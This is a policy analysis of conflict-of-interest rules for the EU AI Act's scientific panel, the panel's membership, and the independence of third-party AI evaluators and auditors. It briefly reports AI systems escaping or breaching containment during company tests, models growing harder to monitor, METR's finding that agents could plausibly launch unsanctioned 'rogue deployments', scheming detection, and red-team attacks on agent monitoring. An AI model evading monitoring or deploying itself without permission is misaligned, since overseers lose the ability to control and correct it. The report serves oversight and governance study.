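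The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, called advanced expertise on AI risks "generally scarce globally" in its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024). FLI wanted the regulation to list technical fields such as model evaluation and safety engineering, and it wanted more seats for non-Europeans. It did not ask for weaker independence rules, and it proposed a two-week deadline for publishing declarations. Its position was compatible with ICCL's, because the Commission could have insisted on strict independence and recruited worldwide.

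Companies had less to say about independence. ACT | The App Association (2024), which represents small software developers, asked for experts from all market sectors, especially small businesses. Many of these businesses probably count as providers of AI systems, so their staff would fail the test in Article 68. The Advisory Forum suits this request better. The Actuarial Association of Europe (2024) supported the draft's broad view of expertise, which included fundamental rights and applied sectors, although the Act mentions only AI. That breadth remained, and applicants needed proven expertise in only one of eight areas. This makes the sixty seats much easier to fill, but it doesn't increase the number of people who understand how frontier models are built.

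The final text, which the Commission adopted in March 2025, dropped the ban on financial interests and the requirement that experts have no conflicts of interest. It kept only the ban on employment and contracts. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) notes that the text also does not expressly treat work for think tanks or rights holders as compromising an expert's independence. So an expert employed by a publisher that is suing OpenAI over copyright is not automatically excluded.

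ICCL had wanted the opposite change, a statement that any conflict on the form makes an applicant ineligible. It had also noticed that the draft contradicted itself, since experts had to have no conflicts, yet officials had to consider "possible conflicts of interests" when assigning tasks. The Commission resolved this by dropping the requirement that experts have no conflicts. ICCL had more success on procedure, since the draft set no deadlines for the AI Office and the final text includes the two-week limit. The draft also required a qualified majority for an alert, and the final text requires only a simple majority, as FLI had wanted.

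The narrower ban is easier to apply than the draft's, because "other interests" could have meant almost anything, including a hope of future work. But its omission of shareholdings is harder to defend. A large holding in one provider is easy to define and gives its owner a direct financial interest in the panel's advice. The Commission could have kept a ban on large holdings without losing many experts, because owners can usually sell shares in listed companies. The exception would be former employees of private companies who cannot sell their shares.

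### No cooling-off period

Neither the regulation nor the call requires a waiting period between working for a provider and joining the panel, or between leaving the panel and joining a provider. Former members remain bound by confidentiality, but the panel's rules don't address the concern that a member might treat a future employer leniently.

The Commission took past ties more seriously in its rules for the experts it appoints to test models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires it to consider an expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared ownership, management, staff or resources. The Commission only has to take these ties into account, so a recent job does not automatically exclude anyone. The provider can also object to the expert, but must give reasons.

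Panel members can become evaluators without a new call for applicants. An engineer who left a provider in March could join the panel in June, because there is no waiting period, but the Commission would have to consider her previous job before letting her test a model. The extra caution seems justified because evaluators may get as much access as the provider's own employees, including to source code and model weights.

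The Future of Life Institute argued in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) that even this test was too narrow, because the draft considered formal contracts but not research funding, access to computing or seats on advisory boards. It also objected that the draft did not require evaluators to declare their interests, a requirement the Commission added to the final version.

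FLI's own proposal would become stricter over time. Until 2 August 2028, people could become evaluators straight after leaving a provider if they had no current ties, because the pool of qualified candidates "remains very limited". After that date, a conflict involving any provider in the previous 12 months would exclude an expert. Officials would also consider older ties, up to three years back, but only to the company whose model was being evaluated. From the start, evaluators could not join a provider, or form other ties with one, for 12 months after their appointment.

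This would bring in recent inside knowledge while it is scarcest, and remove some of the temptation to please a future employer. But the ban on later employment would probably deter some of the people who have that knowledge, since an engineer who leaves industry for a temporary appointment may well want to go back. The August 2028 date is also a guess, and if few independent evaluators have emerged by then, the stricter rules will exclude people the Commission still needs.

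### How nationality quotas narrow the field

The panel also has nationality quotas. At least four-fifths of its members, or 48 of 60, must be nationals of the EU or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of these 30 countries gets at least one seat and at most three. At most 12 seats can go to people from elsewhere, including Americans, Britons, Canadians and Chinese. The Commission also prefers the under-represented gender, but only between equally qualified candidates, so this preference narrows the field very little.

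According to Kai Zenner's *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), member states used their power to approve the regulation to press for national quotas. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply an expert on advanced AI. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee, part of a professional society of computer scientists, worried more about the maximum of three in its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024), because scarce expertise may exist only in certain regions. FLI wanted to give each country one seat and open the rest to anyone. It thought this would still guarantee Europeans a majority, but 30 of 60 seats is exactly half.

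The worked example in the previous section ended with 145 people who understood frontier models and passed every independence filter. Suppose 72 of them come from outside the 30 countries, 60 come from four large EU countries (15 from each), and the other 13 come from 13 different countries. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the quotas interact with the independence rule.

| Where the candidates come from | Qualified and independent | Most who can get a seat |
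|---|---|---|
| Outside the 30 countries | 72 | 12 |
| Four large EU countries | 60 | 12 |
| Thirteen other countries, one each | 13 | 13 |
| The remaining thirteen countries | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 145 | 37 |

The Commission would have to fill the other 23 seats with Europeans who know less about frontier models, or leave them empty. Leaving them empty would reduce the number of outsiders allowed, because the four-fifths rule applies to the experts actually on the panel, so a panel with 25 Europeans could have only six outsiders.

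Relaxing the independence rule might not put more people who understand frontier models on the panel. In the earlier example, dropping the filters on shares and recent employment brought back 115 people. If all of them were American or came from the four large countries, the panel would still have only 37 members who understood frontier models. The Commission would have better candidates for those seats, but it could not add more seats for them. When talent is concentrated in a few countries, the quotas can therefore limit the panel's expertise more than the independence rule does.

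The regulation's quota of one to three experts per country applies only if suitable people apply and the panel can still cover the relevant areas of expertise. (The draft, as FLI quoted it, had only the first condition.) Zenner urged the Commission to use this exception, but the regulation's preamble says that no country should have more than three experts "in any event", and the exception does not extend to the four-fifths rule. The Commission can probably leave a country out, but cannot give its seat to a fourth German or a thirteenth outsider. Using the exception would not help in the example, because the minimum of one seat per country does not keep the 108 other experts out.

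Two things make the quotas less restrictive. They count nationality rather than residence, so a Lithuanian who has spent ten years in San Francisco fills a Lithuanian seat. The panel also does not need sixty people who understand frontier models, because one rapporteur and two contributors do most of the work on a task. Thirty-seven experts could staff a dozen tasks at once. They would still have to persuade their colleagues, because an alert needs 31 votes and the 37 may not all agree.

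Hundreds of people applied, according to Zenner, so the European Commission nominally had plenty of choice. Its list of members shows that it still came close to the limits. Eleven members are from outside the 30 countries, one fewer than the maximum. Of the 30, seven have their full three seats and only Liechtenstein has none.

Zenner would also have allowed more ties to industry. The best people in AI often have research grants or testing contracts from companies, he argued, and this need not matter if enough members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group. The regulation requires every member to be independent, so it does not allow that approach for contracts that could affect independence. The Hopveus judgment suggests that the approach would be legally risky anyway, because a single expert's conflict of interest was one reason the court overturned the decision in that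 case.

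## Who was appointed to the European panel under that rule

The rule allowed the Commission to appoint people with a lot of experience testing frontier models. The sixty members include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which test providers' models, and the head of AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI companies. At least two members used to work for OpenAI. These members were eligible because the rule concerns an expert's own contracts and current job. A slightly stricter version would have excluded several of them.

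### A year from call to appointment

The Commission opened its call on 16 June 2025, closed it 90 days later and appointed the panel on 1 June 2026. Zenner mentioned hundreds of applicants. Even if there were only 300, that would be five for every seat.

Selection took eight and a half months. The European Commission's press release announcing the result, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), does not explain why. Officials had to check the ties of hundreds of people and meet the national quotas. According to Zenner, member states also recommended candidates, so some of the time may have gone on negotiation. Zenner urged the Commission not to trust those recommendations blindly.

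The wait was probably hardest on freelancers and would hardly have affected professors with university salaries. The call banned contracts with providers from the day of application, so an independent tester who applied in September 2025 had to turn down providers' work until the following June without knowing whether she would get a seat. If she got one, the ban would last until mid-2028. The declarations stayed current despite the delay because the European Commission (2025) regulation requires experts to update them before appointment and whenever their circumstances change.

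The panel started work two months before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff at that point. The panel is larger than the unit it helps, but its members work part-time.

### Where the members work

According to the European Commission, most members work in academia, and the others work for organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. Employers' announcements and public information about members' careers give more detail about fifteen of them. The table counts each person once, by their main or latest known job.

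| Type of organisation | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and academic institutes | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo (Cambridge); Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Zhijing Jin (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) | 6 |
| Evaluators and auditors | Michael Chen and Hjalmar Wijk (METR); Marius Hobbhahn and Charlotte Stix (Apollo Research); Miles Brundage (AVERI) | 5 |
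| Non-profit research laboratories | Yoshua Bengio (LawZero); Jacob Hilton (Alignment Research Center); Mantas Mazeika (Center for AI Safety) | 3 |
| Policy institutes | Kamilė Lukošiūtė (GovAI, in 2025) | 1 |

The University of Cambridge, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026) announced their own people's appointments to the panel. The 2025 annual report of GovAI, an AI governance research institute, lists Lukošiūtė among its new research scholars.

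These are minimum numbers. They come from announcements and career histories, not the members' declarations, so they do not show who owns shares, holds a grant or has done private consulting. Organisations that publicise their staff's appointments in English are also overrepresented. ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers, counts ten of its own people on the panel, but some of them may already be in the table. The table includes no public bodies, although the Commission says that some members work for organisations linked to the public sector. Since "most" of sixty means at least 31, roughly 25 of the 45 people missing from the table must be academics.

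At least five members, or one in twelve, come from organisations that specialise in testing or auditing AI companies. Zenner had argued that the panel could not be effective without such people. These five have a small share of the votes, but they are enough to staff one three-person task and most of another.

### When the employer has the contract

Apollo Research partnered with OpenAI to test the o1 model before its release in 2024. Hobbhahn runs Apollo, and Stix has worked on policy there. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay. METR also needs agreements with providers to test models that are not yet public.

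The regulation requires an expert to be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a provider. Apollo is a separate legal person, so Hobbhahn would not be a party to its agreement with OpenAI even if he signed it on Apollo's behalf. A freelancer whom OpenAI hired directly to run the same tests would have her own contract and almost certainly could not serve.

This distinction no longer holds if a provider makes each tester sign a personal confidentiality agreement before seeing an unreleased model. The tester then has a contract with the provider, even if all the money goes to her employer, so a literal reading of the 2025 call would exclude her.

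There is a reasonable case for counting employers' contracts too. The aim stated in the regulation's preamble is to avoid conflicts of interest, and someone who runs a testing organisation has a conflict of duty whoever the parties to the contract are. A court that gave more weight to this aim than to the rule's grammar could decide that the Commission had read its own rule too narrowly.

A rule that counted all of an employer's contracts would exclude nearly everyone. Most universities buy software or cloud computing from Google or Microsoft, which gives a statistics professor no reason to flatter either company. The Commission could count only contracts for testing or advising on models, or only those that bring in a large share of the employer's income. The income test would exclude experts from a small evaluator with one big client, but not those from a university with thousands of suppliers.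 It would not exclude experts from an evaluator that takes no money from providers but would have nothing to test if they withdrew access.

The evaluators' ties matter more for some tasks than for others. If a provider's safety file relied on Apollo's test results and the panel had to say whether the file was convincing, Hobbhahn and Stix would be judging their own organisation's work. A similar overlap counted against the European Medicines Agency in the Hopveus case. But neither evaluator would have an obvious conflict if the panel were designing a test for a kind of model that Apollo had never examined.

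Evaluators also have an interest in more outside testing. The panel advises the AI Office on how to evaluate models, and if it recommends more outside tests, organisations that sell or carry them out will probably get more work. This could make an evaluator too demanding of a provider rather than too lenient. A ban on ties to providers does not address this interest, because evaluators have it even if no provider has ever paid them.

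The Commission's page on the panel lists no restrictions on particular members, and its report on the November meeting records no recusals. Officials may still have imposed restrictions or recusals, because they don't have to publish them. If they haven't, they could sensibly start by barring evaluators from serving as rapporteurs on models their employers have tested. Those evaluators could still answer the rapporteur's questions, so the panel would keep most of the benefit of their knowledge.

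### Former OpenAI staff

Hilton worked at OpenAI on learning from human feedback, scaling laws (which describe how models improve with size, data and computing power) and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*. This gives the panel experience of training models inside a frontier company, which is some of the hardest knowledge to get elsewhere. Brundage worked at OpenAI on policy and on the company's readiness for more advanced AI, which would help with questions about how a provider makes decisions.

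Hilton left in 2023 and Brundage in October 2024. Brundage's paper on auditing uses a one-year definition of a frontier system, and by that definition neither man had inside experience of a frontier model when the Commission appointed him. They may still know how the company plans a training run or decides on a release.

Stricter rules would have affected the evaluators and the former employees differently.

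| Rule | Hobbhahn and Stix | Chen and Wijk | Brundage | Hilton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission's rule, counting only personal contracts | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible |
| The same rule, also counting employers' testing contracts | Excluded | Probably excluded | Depends on AVERI's contracts | Probably eligible |
| Two-year cooling-off period before appointment | Eligible | Eligible | Excluded | Eligible |
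| Five-year cooling-off period before appointment | Eligible | Eligible | Excluded | Excluded |

A five-year cooling-off period and a ban on experts whose employers had testing contracts would together probably have excluded all six. The Commission had enough applicants to fill their seats, but it would have lost several people who had worked with unreleased models.

Recusal would do less harm. If all six abstained on an alert about OpenAI, the panel would need 31 votes from the other 54 members, or 57%, which is not much harder than a simple majority. The panel would lose more if the six also had to stay out of the discussion.

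The length of the selection process would also have affected how a one-year cooling-off period applied. Brundage had left OpenAI less than eleven months before applications closed but 19 months before the panel was appointed, so he would have met the requirement only if it was measured at appointment.

### Nationality and workplace

A recount of the European Commission's list gives 49 members from the EU, Iceland and Norway, and 11 from elsewhere. Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom have two each, and Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine have one each. Switzerland belongs to EFTA, a trade association, but the regulation counts only EFTA countries that are also in the European Economic Area, so the Swiss member is among the 11. This is easy to miss because the Commission, when it announced the call, said that 80% of experts had to come from the EU or EFTA.

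The panel has 11 outsiders, one fewer than the limit, and officials may have wanted a margin. With 12, a full panel would have had exactly the 48 Europeans it needed, so one European resignation would have broken the four-fifths rule until a replacement arrived. With 11, the panel needs only 44 Europeans and can lose five.

More of the panel's expertise comes from outside the EU than the members' nationalities suggest. Twelve of the fifteen people in the table of employers work, or recently worked, for organisations in the United Kingdom, the United States or Canada, and eight of those twelve are EU nationals. For example, the Irish chair and an Italian member work at Cambridge, and Mazeika, who fills one of Lithuania's two seats, works for an American non-profit. There is less movement in the other direction, but the Egyptian, Ukrainian and Chinese members all have ties to the Max Planck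 institute in Germany.

These fifteen are not a random sample, and the other members are probably far more likely to work in the EU. But all five evaluators and auditors work for British or American organisations. The Commission seems to have met its quotas partly by appointing Europeans who had gone abroad to work on frontier AI. These appointments probably improved the panel's expertise, and they make the quotas look less harmful than Zenner feared, but they do less for a government that hoped a national seat would strengthen expertise at home.

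### The first six months

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. According to the Commission, members discussed incidents in which companies lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better ones. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

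The European Commission says the panel contributed to the AI Office's questions after that meeting. According to Uuk, the Commission asked both companies in November for more information, including about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That question may be the clearest sign of the panel's influence, because the topic had been on its agenda in October. But the reports were public, so officials could have thought of the question themselves.

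The known questions are sensible. For instance, a request for every breach of containment requires a company to reveal any it had not disclosed. But a good lawyer could have written that question without testing a model. The Commission has described the topics but has not published the full text of the questions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the panel asked for particular logs, test settings or earlier warnings that only a specialist would know to request.

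The replies are a better measure of the panel's competence, since someone who has run similar tests should notice if a company leaves out a failed safeguard. According to Stanciuc, formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. Even a decision to investigate would reveal little about the panel unless the Commission explained how the experts had influenced that decision.

Part of the dispute is also legal. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. In October lawyers disputed whether the Act covered the incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter suggested the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The panel's experts could explain what the tests were for and how close the models were to release, but they cannot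 settle what the exemption means.

The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, at its second regular meeting. The AI Office briefed members on its enforcement work and invited them to propose topics. Members then discussed the scope of their first projects, which cover evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and other social risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The week before, the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and the vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, had met the Advisory Forum and the AI Board, where member states are represented.

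That is a modest amount of work for almost a quarter of a two-year term. The Commission's report on the November meeting mentions no qualified alert, the panel's strongest power. The United Nations' 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had already published a brief on the OpenAI incident on 21 September (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). The comparison is a little unfair, because the European panel was helping officials question companies, and much of that work is confidential. The incidents also show a limit that better appointments would not have removed. The panel had existed for weeks when OpenAI disclosed its breach in July, but outside experts could hardly have raised an alarm about a test they did not know was happening.

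### Objections to the membership

The main criticisms predate the appointments, so they concern the kinds of people the Commission might choose. ICCL wanted the Commission to eliminate conflicts of interest rather than manage them. By that standard, the appointments of Hobbhahn and Stix are hard to defend, because their employer, Apollo, has worked with OpenAI. ICCL could fairly add that hundreds of people applied and that the Commission never showed it needed these two. The best defence of the appointments is that far fewer people have tested an unreleased frontier model than can study AI, and that the Commission can keep both members out of decisions about Apollo's partners.

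Zenner feared the opposite mistake. He thought earlier European expert groups had contained too many AI generalists, and he warned against "a panel of retirees, detached from cutting-edge AI model development". He wanted members in their twenties and thirties who were shaping frontier AI and had time to do the work. The evaluators and several of the younger researchers fit that description well. It is less clear how many other members do. The Commission's broad list of eligible subjects allowed it to appoint people who had never evaluated a frontier model.

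The Commission's general defence is that the members are independent, serve in a personal capacity and have each signed declarations of confidentiality and commitment. Its press release also lists industry among their areas of experience. The Commission evidently sees industry experience as a qualification, which fits a rule without a cooling-off period.

Providers could object to members for the opposite reason, that they have already made up their minds. Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, said in September that the OpenAI incident raised "serious questions about the way AI agents are currently trained". In October he urged safety researchers to leave frontier companies. His opinions may well be right, and are part of why a regulator would want his advice. But OpenAI could argue that he had judged the incident before the European panel discussed it, and the ban on employment and contracts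 does not cover that complaint. If the Commission opens a formal case, it would be safer to choose a rapporteur other than Bengio.

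## Evaluators and auditors who depend on the companies they examine

The evaluators on the European panel come from a small group of organisations that regulators in several countries rely on. Staff at these organisations have tested frontier models, sometimes before release, without being employed by a provider. But a provider decides who may test an unreleased model, when and on what terms, and sometimes pays for the work.

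### Why regulators rely on evaluators

Third-party evaluators are the main group outside the providers with hands-on experience of frontier models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the EU, calls them "crucial to supporting trusted adoption of advanced AI" in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

European rules also depend on these evaluators. A provider that signs and follows the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is presumed to comply with the AI Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, signatories must undergo independent external evaluations, but only as far as they can find qualified assessors. A shortage of assessors could therefore excuse a provider from outside testing.

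Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders could feasibly learn. But it argues that detecting *scheming*, in which a model hides its true goals, takes different skills from building models, and that one evaluator can use those skills at several companies. If so, someone who has tested models from three providers may notice a problem that one provider's own staff see as normal.

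### What providers control

Evaluators seldom get a model more than a few weeks before launch, and often have only days to test it, according to Brundage and colleagues. During that time the provider may change the model or limit how many requests evaluators can send. An evaluator who fails to make a model do something dangerous in five days cannot be sure whether the model is safe or the test was too short. Fathom, an AI governance organisation, points out in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that an evaluator's access shapes its entire method.

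METR's record shows that much of this work needs the developer's cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, and developers took part in 12 of them. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. An evaluator can also test a closed model after release without asking its developer, but that is too late to influence the launch.

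Providers have good reasons to be careful, because a leak could reveal trade secrets or help an attacker. METR therefore sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, and that they refer to it by a codename. METR's *Updates* describe two security incidents at METR in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Promises of secrecy may stop evaluators on an advisory panel, like former employees, from mentioning something important.

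The Frontier Model Forum, the providers' industry body, accepts that outside assessors can confirm safety claims and supply missing expertise. But its *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* recommends such assessments "where appropriate", and without a legal requirement the companies decide when they are appropriate.

### Who pays

METR takes no money from AI companies. It says it is funded mainly by donations and refuses any that employees of frontier companies make or direct. In the six months to August 2026, it raised commitments of about $71 million. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which it calls "significant free tokens", for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a company stopped providing these tokens, all of this work would become more expensive.

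Apollo Research, by contrast, generally charges market rates. It refuses work if payment depends on the outcome, and accepts no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also recuses any employee with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation. One advantage of charging a normal fee rather than accepting favours is that everyone can see what the evaluator stands to lose.

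But Apollo's commercial interests have grown. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, and that it had raised money from investors. A separate part of the company now builds tools for monitoring AI agents and is seeking its first customers among companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents (Apollo Research, 2026). Some of the companies Apollo evaluates could therefore also buy its products. Apollo has reserved board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders, and who are allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations. These directors would have a reason to object if a sales contract started to influence an evaluation, but they would first have to learn about it.

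SecureBio tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. It asks for-profit companies to cover its costs for some engagements, takes no payment for others, and discloses in its public reports which arrangement applied.

### What METR conceded in its 2026 pilot

METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026 is a good test of whether refusing company money is enough. The companies gave METR much deeper access than evaluators usually get, sharing their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and a lot of private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to shut down.

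The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements. They did have other forms of control, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains:

- A company could leave without any public notice until it approved the release of its private information.
- It could redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
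- It saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to comments.

METR also admits that its need for good working relationships affected its judgement. It had a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful editor might have cut those claims anyway. The missing comparisons matter more, because a regulator with limited staff would want them when deciding which company to investigate first.

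Companies' ability to leave silently also makes the results harder to interpret. If a fifth company had joined, found that its safeguards looked poor and left, the public would have seen the same list of four participants. METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* similarly said in 2024 that METR had never meant to claim it had audited anything.

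METR has published bad news about AI companies despite depending on them. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents, and another later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety research group. METR says the testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. But the companies had agreed to the exercises and could fix what the testers found. A finding that might lead to a fine would test their relationship with METR more severely.

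### A proposal for professional auditors

The January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues proposes turning this voluntary testing into a profession. Its authors have an interest in the idea, since they include staff of METR and Apollo. Brundage, the lead author, co-founded AVERI to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal" (Brundage, *The Launch of AVERI*). Six of the authors also sit on the European panel, although authorship did not require agreement with every claim.

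An auditor in their sense would use confidential evidence to check a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with outside standards. The paper sets out four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current practice, in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At level 2, the auditor sees more private information and examines the whole organisation, including how it makes safety decisions. At level 4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. This scale would help a regulator decide how much weight to give an evaluator's report, since "independently tested" can describe anything from a few days of questions to months of inspection.

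The paper proposes independence rules for both individuals and firms. Auditors would disclose financial and advisory ties, ideally in a public register. Firms would keep auditing strictly separate from consulting, and their pay could not depend on what they found. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. The paper also proposes two-way cooling-off periods but does not say how long they should last.

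An audit firm should also avoid depending on any one client for a large part of its income. In other fields the limit is typically 10% or 15% of yearly fees. A firm that audited only frontier companies would need at least seven clients to keep each within 15%, and at least ten to keep each within 10%. METR has piloted risk assessments with five companies. A firm with five equal clients would get 20% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher limit. A firm could also take other kinds of work, as long as it did not consult for the companies it audited.

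The paper makes a further concession for people who have recently left a provider. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many of them, they could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task while someone else led the audit. The firm would have to justify this exception and disclose it prominently.

### When an auditor owns shares

Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that develop it, and Brundage and colleagues concede that excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors. In the main text of their paper, they recommend that individual auditors have no direct financial stake in a company they assess, but a footnote relaxes this for everyone except the lead auditor. Lead auditors may not directly own shares in the audited company and must disclose indirect conflicts, such as an investment in a fund that holds its shares. Other team members may own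 shares in the company if they disclose them.

Suppose an engineer leaves provider A with shares worth $2 million on paper. A is a private company, so she cannot sell them. She joins an audit firm on a salary of $200,000. The table compares the paper's compromise with the recusal rule that Apollo Research applies to its own staff, leaving aside any cooling-off period.

| What the engineer wants to do | Brundage and colleagues' compromise | Apollo's rule |
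|---|---|---|
| Lead the audit of A | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Test A's safeguards as a team member | Allowed if she discloses the shares | Not allowed |
| Lead the audit of A's rival, B | Allowed, probably with disclosure | Probably allowed |
| Lead the audit of A after selling her shares | Allowed | Allowed |

If a critical audit cut A's value by 5%, she would lose $100,000, or half a year's salary. Her incentive to be lenient is the same whether she leads the audit or only tests the safeguards. The compromise works only if the lead auditor can check her work for bias. If nobody else on the team understands A's monitoring records and she reports that they are complete, the lead has little choice but to believe her.

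Brundage and colleagues recognise that a lead could become a front for a conflicted subcontractor, and suggest that leads sign their findings. A signature would give the lead a reason to check the engineer's work, but not the knowledge to do it. It would be better to treat her findings differently depending on whether they favour the company. If she says that a safeguard is weak, she is speaking against her own financial interest, so the team can take the warning seriously. If she says that it works, an auditor without shares should repeat the test. No rule about roles can prevent her from keeping quiet about a weakness that nobody else would think to look for.

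Her shares in A also give her an incentive to be too harsh in the audit of B. If a bad report led customers to leave B for A, raising A's value by 2%, she would gain $40,000. The ban on leads owning shares doesn't address this because it covers only the company under audit. Extending it to rivals would be easy to write into the rules, but it would bar her from leading the audit of any frontier company until she could sell.

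Auditors could reasonably be required to sell any shares they are free to sell, leaving an exception only for those who can't sell. They should also disclose roughly how much they own, since a reader would judge $2,000 and $2 million very differently.

### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators themselves have begun to agree on common terms. In December 2025 eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum: METR, AVERI, SecureBio, RAND, Transluce, Princeton HAL, the Collective Intelligence Project and Meridian Labs. Their first standard, AEF-1, sets a baseline for the agreements under which evaluators work.

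According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and bans payment that depends on results. Evaluators choose their own methods, so a provider cannot limit them to confirming tests it has already run. Reports should name the evaluator and explain the scope of the work, limits on access and any constraints on publication. Readers can then tell whether a reassuring result came from a thorough test or from a few days with a restricted version of the model.

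SecureBio helped to write AEF-1 and follows it in every model assessment. It asks for versions of a model without safety filters, and states in its public report if its access was inadequate. Developers see the report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they have no authority to redact results for being unfavourable. If SecureBio removes something, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. METR's pilot report includes a similar statement, and in both cases readers have to trust the evaluator's opinion of what is material.

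A provider that dislikes the standard's terms can avoid them by hiring an evaluator who has not adopted the standard, unless customers or regulators refuse to accept the results. Regulators could give the standard more force with little effort by relying only on evaluations that meet it.

### Reducing the dependence

Even full disclosure does not remove bias. METR has been unusually frank about holding back unflattering claims, but its readers still do not know what those claims were. Disclosure helps most when a regulator can respond to it, for instance by asking a second evaluator to repeat the work. Probably only a few hundred people worldwide do this work full-time, so a second team may be hard to find. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, including graduate students, many of whom already have the technical skills. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit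 institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) also treats finding enough qualified auditors as one of the main obstacles to the institute's plan for independent audits.

The threat of losing access is harder to deal with because it can influence an evaluator even if the company never carries it out or mentions it. An evaluator that expects to need access to the company's next model already has a reason to soften its current report. Critics may also fear that a company will suspend their accounts or sue them. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for testing in good faith, but even without a law, companies could promise not to retaliate.

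Legal powers to order access, which the European Commission now has, would weaken the threat considerably, but they cannot replace all the benefits of goodwill. METR thanks company staff for putting substantial effort into its pilot, and a company forced by law to cooperate might hand over only the required files. Apollo wants evaluators embedded in companies with the same access as employees, because tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development (Apollo Research's *Our blog*). Embedded evaluators would learn much more, but they would also spend months alongside the people they were supposed to judge.

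Financial auditing provides the clearest example of how payment can compromise independence. According to Brundage and colleagues, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen was checking work it had helped to design, and a critical audit put both sources of income at risk. An AI evaluator would have a similar conflict of interest if it sold monitoring software to a provider and then assessed how well the provider monitored its models. Apollo's separate product team reduces this risk, but a rule barring Apollo from evaluating how its customers use its products would reduce it further.

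After Enron collapsed, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI that could set standards, fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. It could test an audit's quality by having another auditor repeat it with the same access. To guard against capture, several governments would appoint board members, many of them from outside the AI and auditing industries. The American board's record is mixed, since its inspections have repeatedly found auditors ticking boxes and overlooking details. An AI version would also need inspectors who understand frontier models, recruited from the same small pool as the auditors and AI providers. Brundage and colleagues argue that the body should at least be able to pay more than a government department.

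Changing who pays evaluators would remove the most obvious pressure on them. The paper lists insurers, business customers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator as possible sources, without choosing between them, and calls for progress by the end of 2026. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. An evaluator would no longer depend on one client, but if the Forum also chose the evaluators, the industry would still control who examined it. A compulsory levy distributed by a regulator would avoid this.

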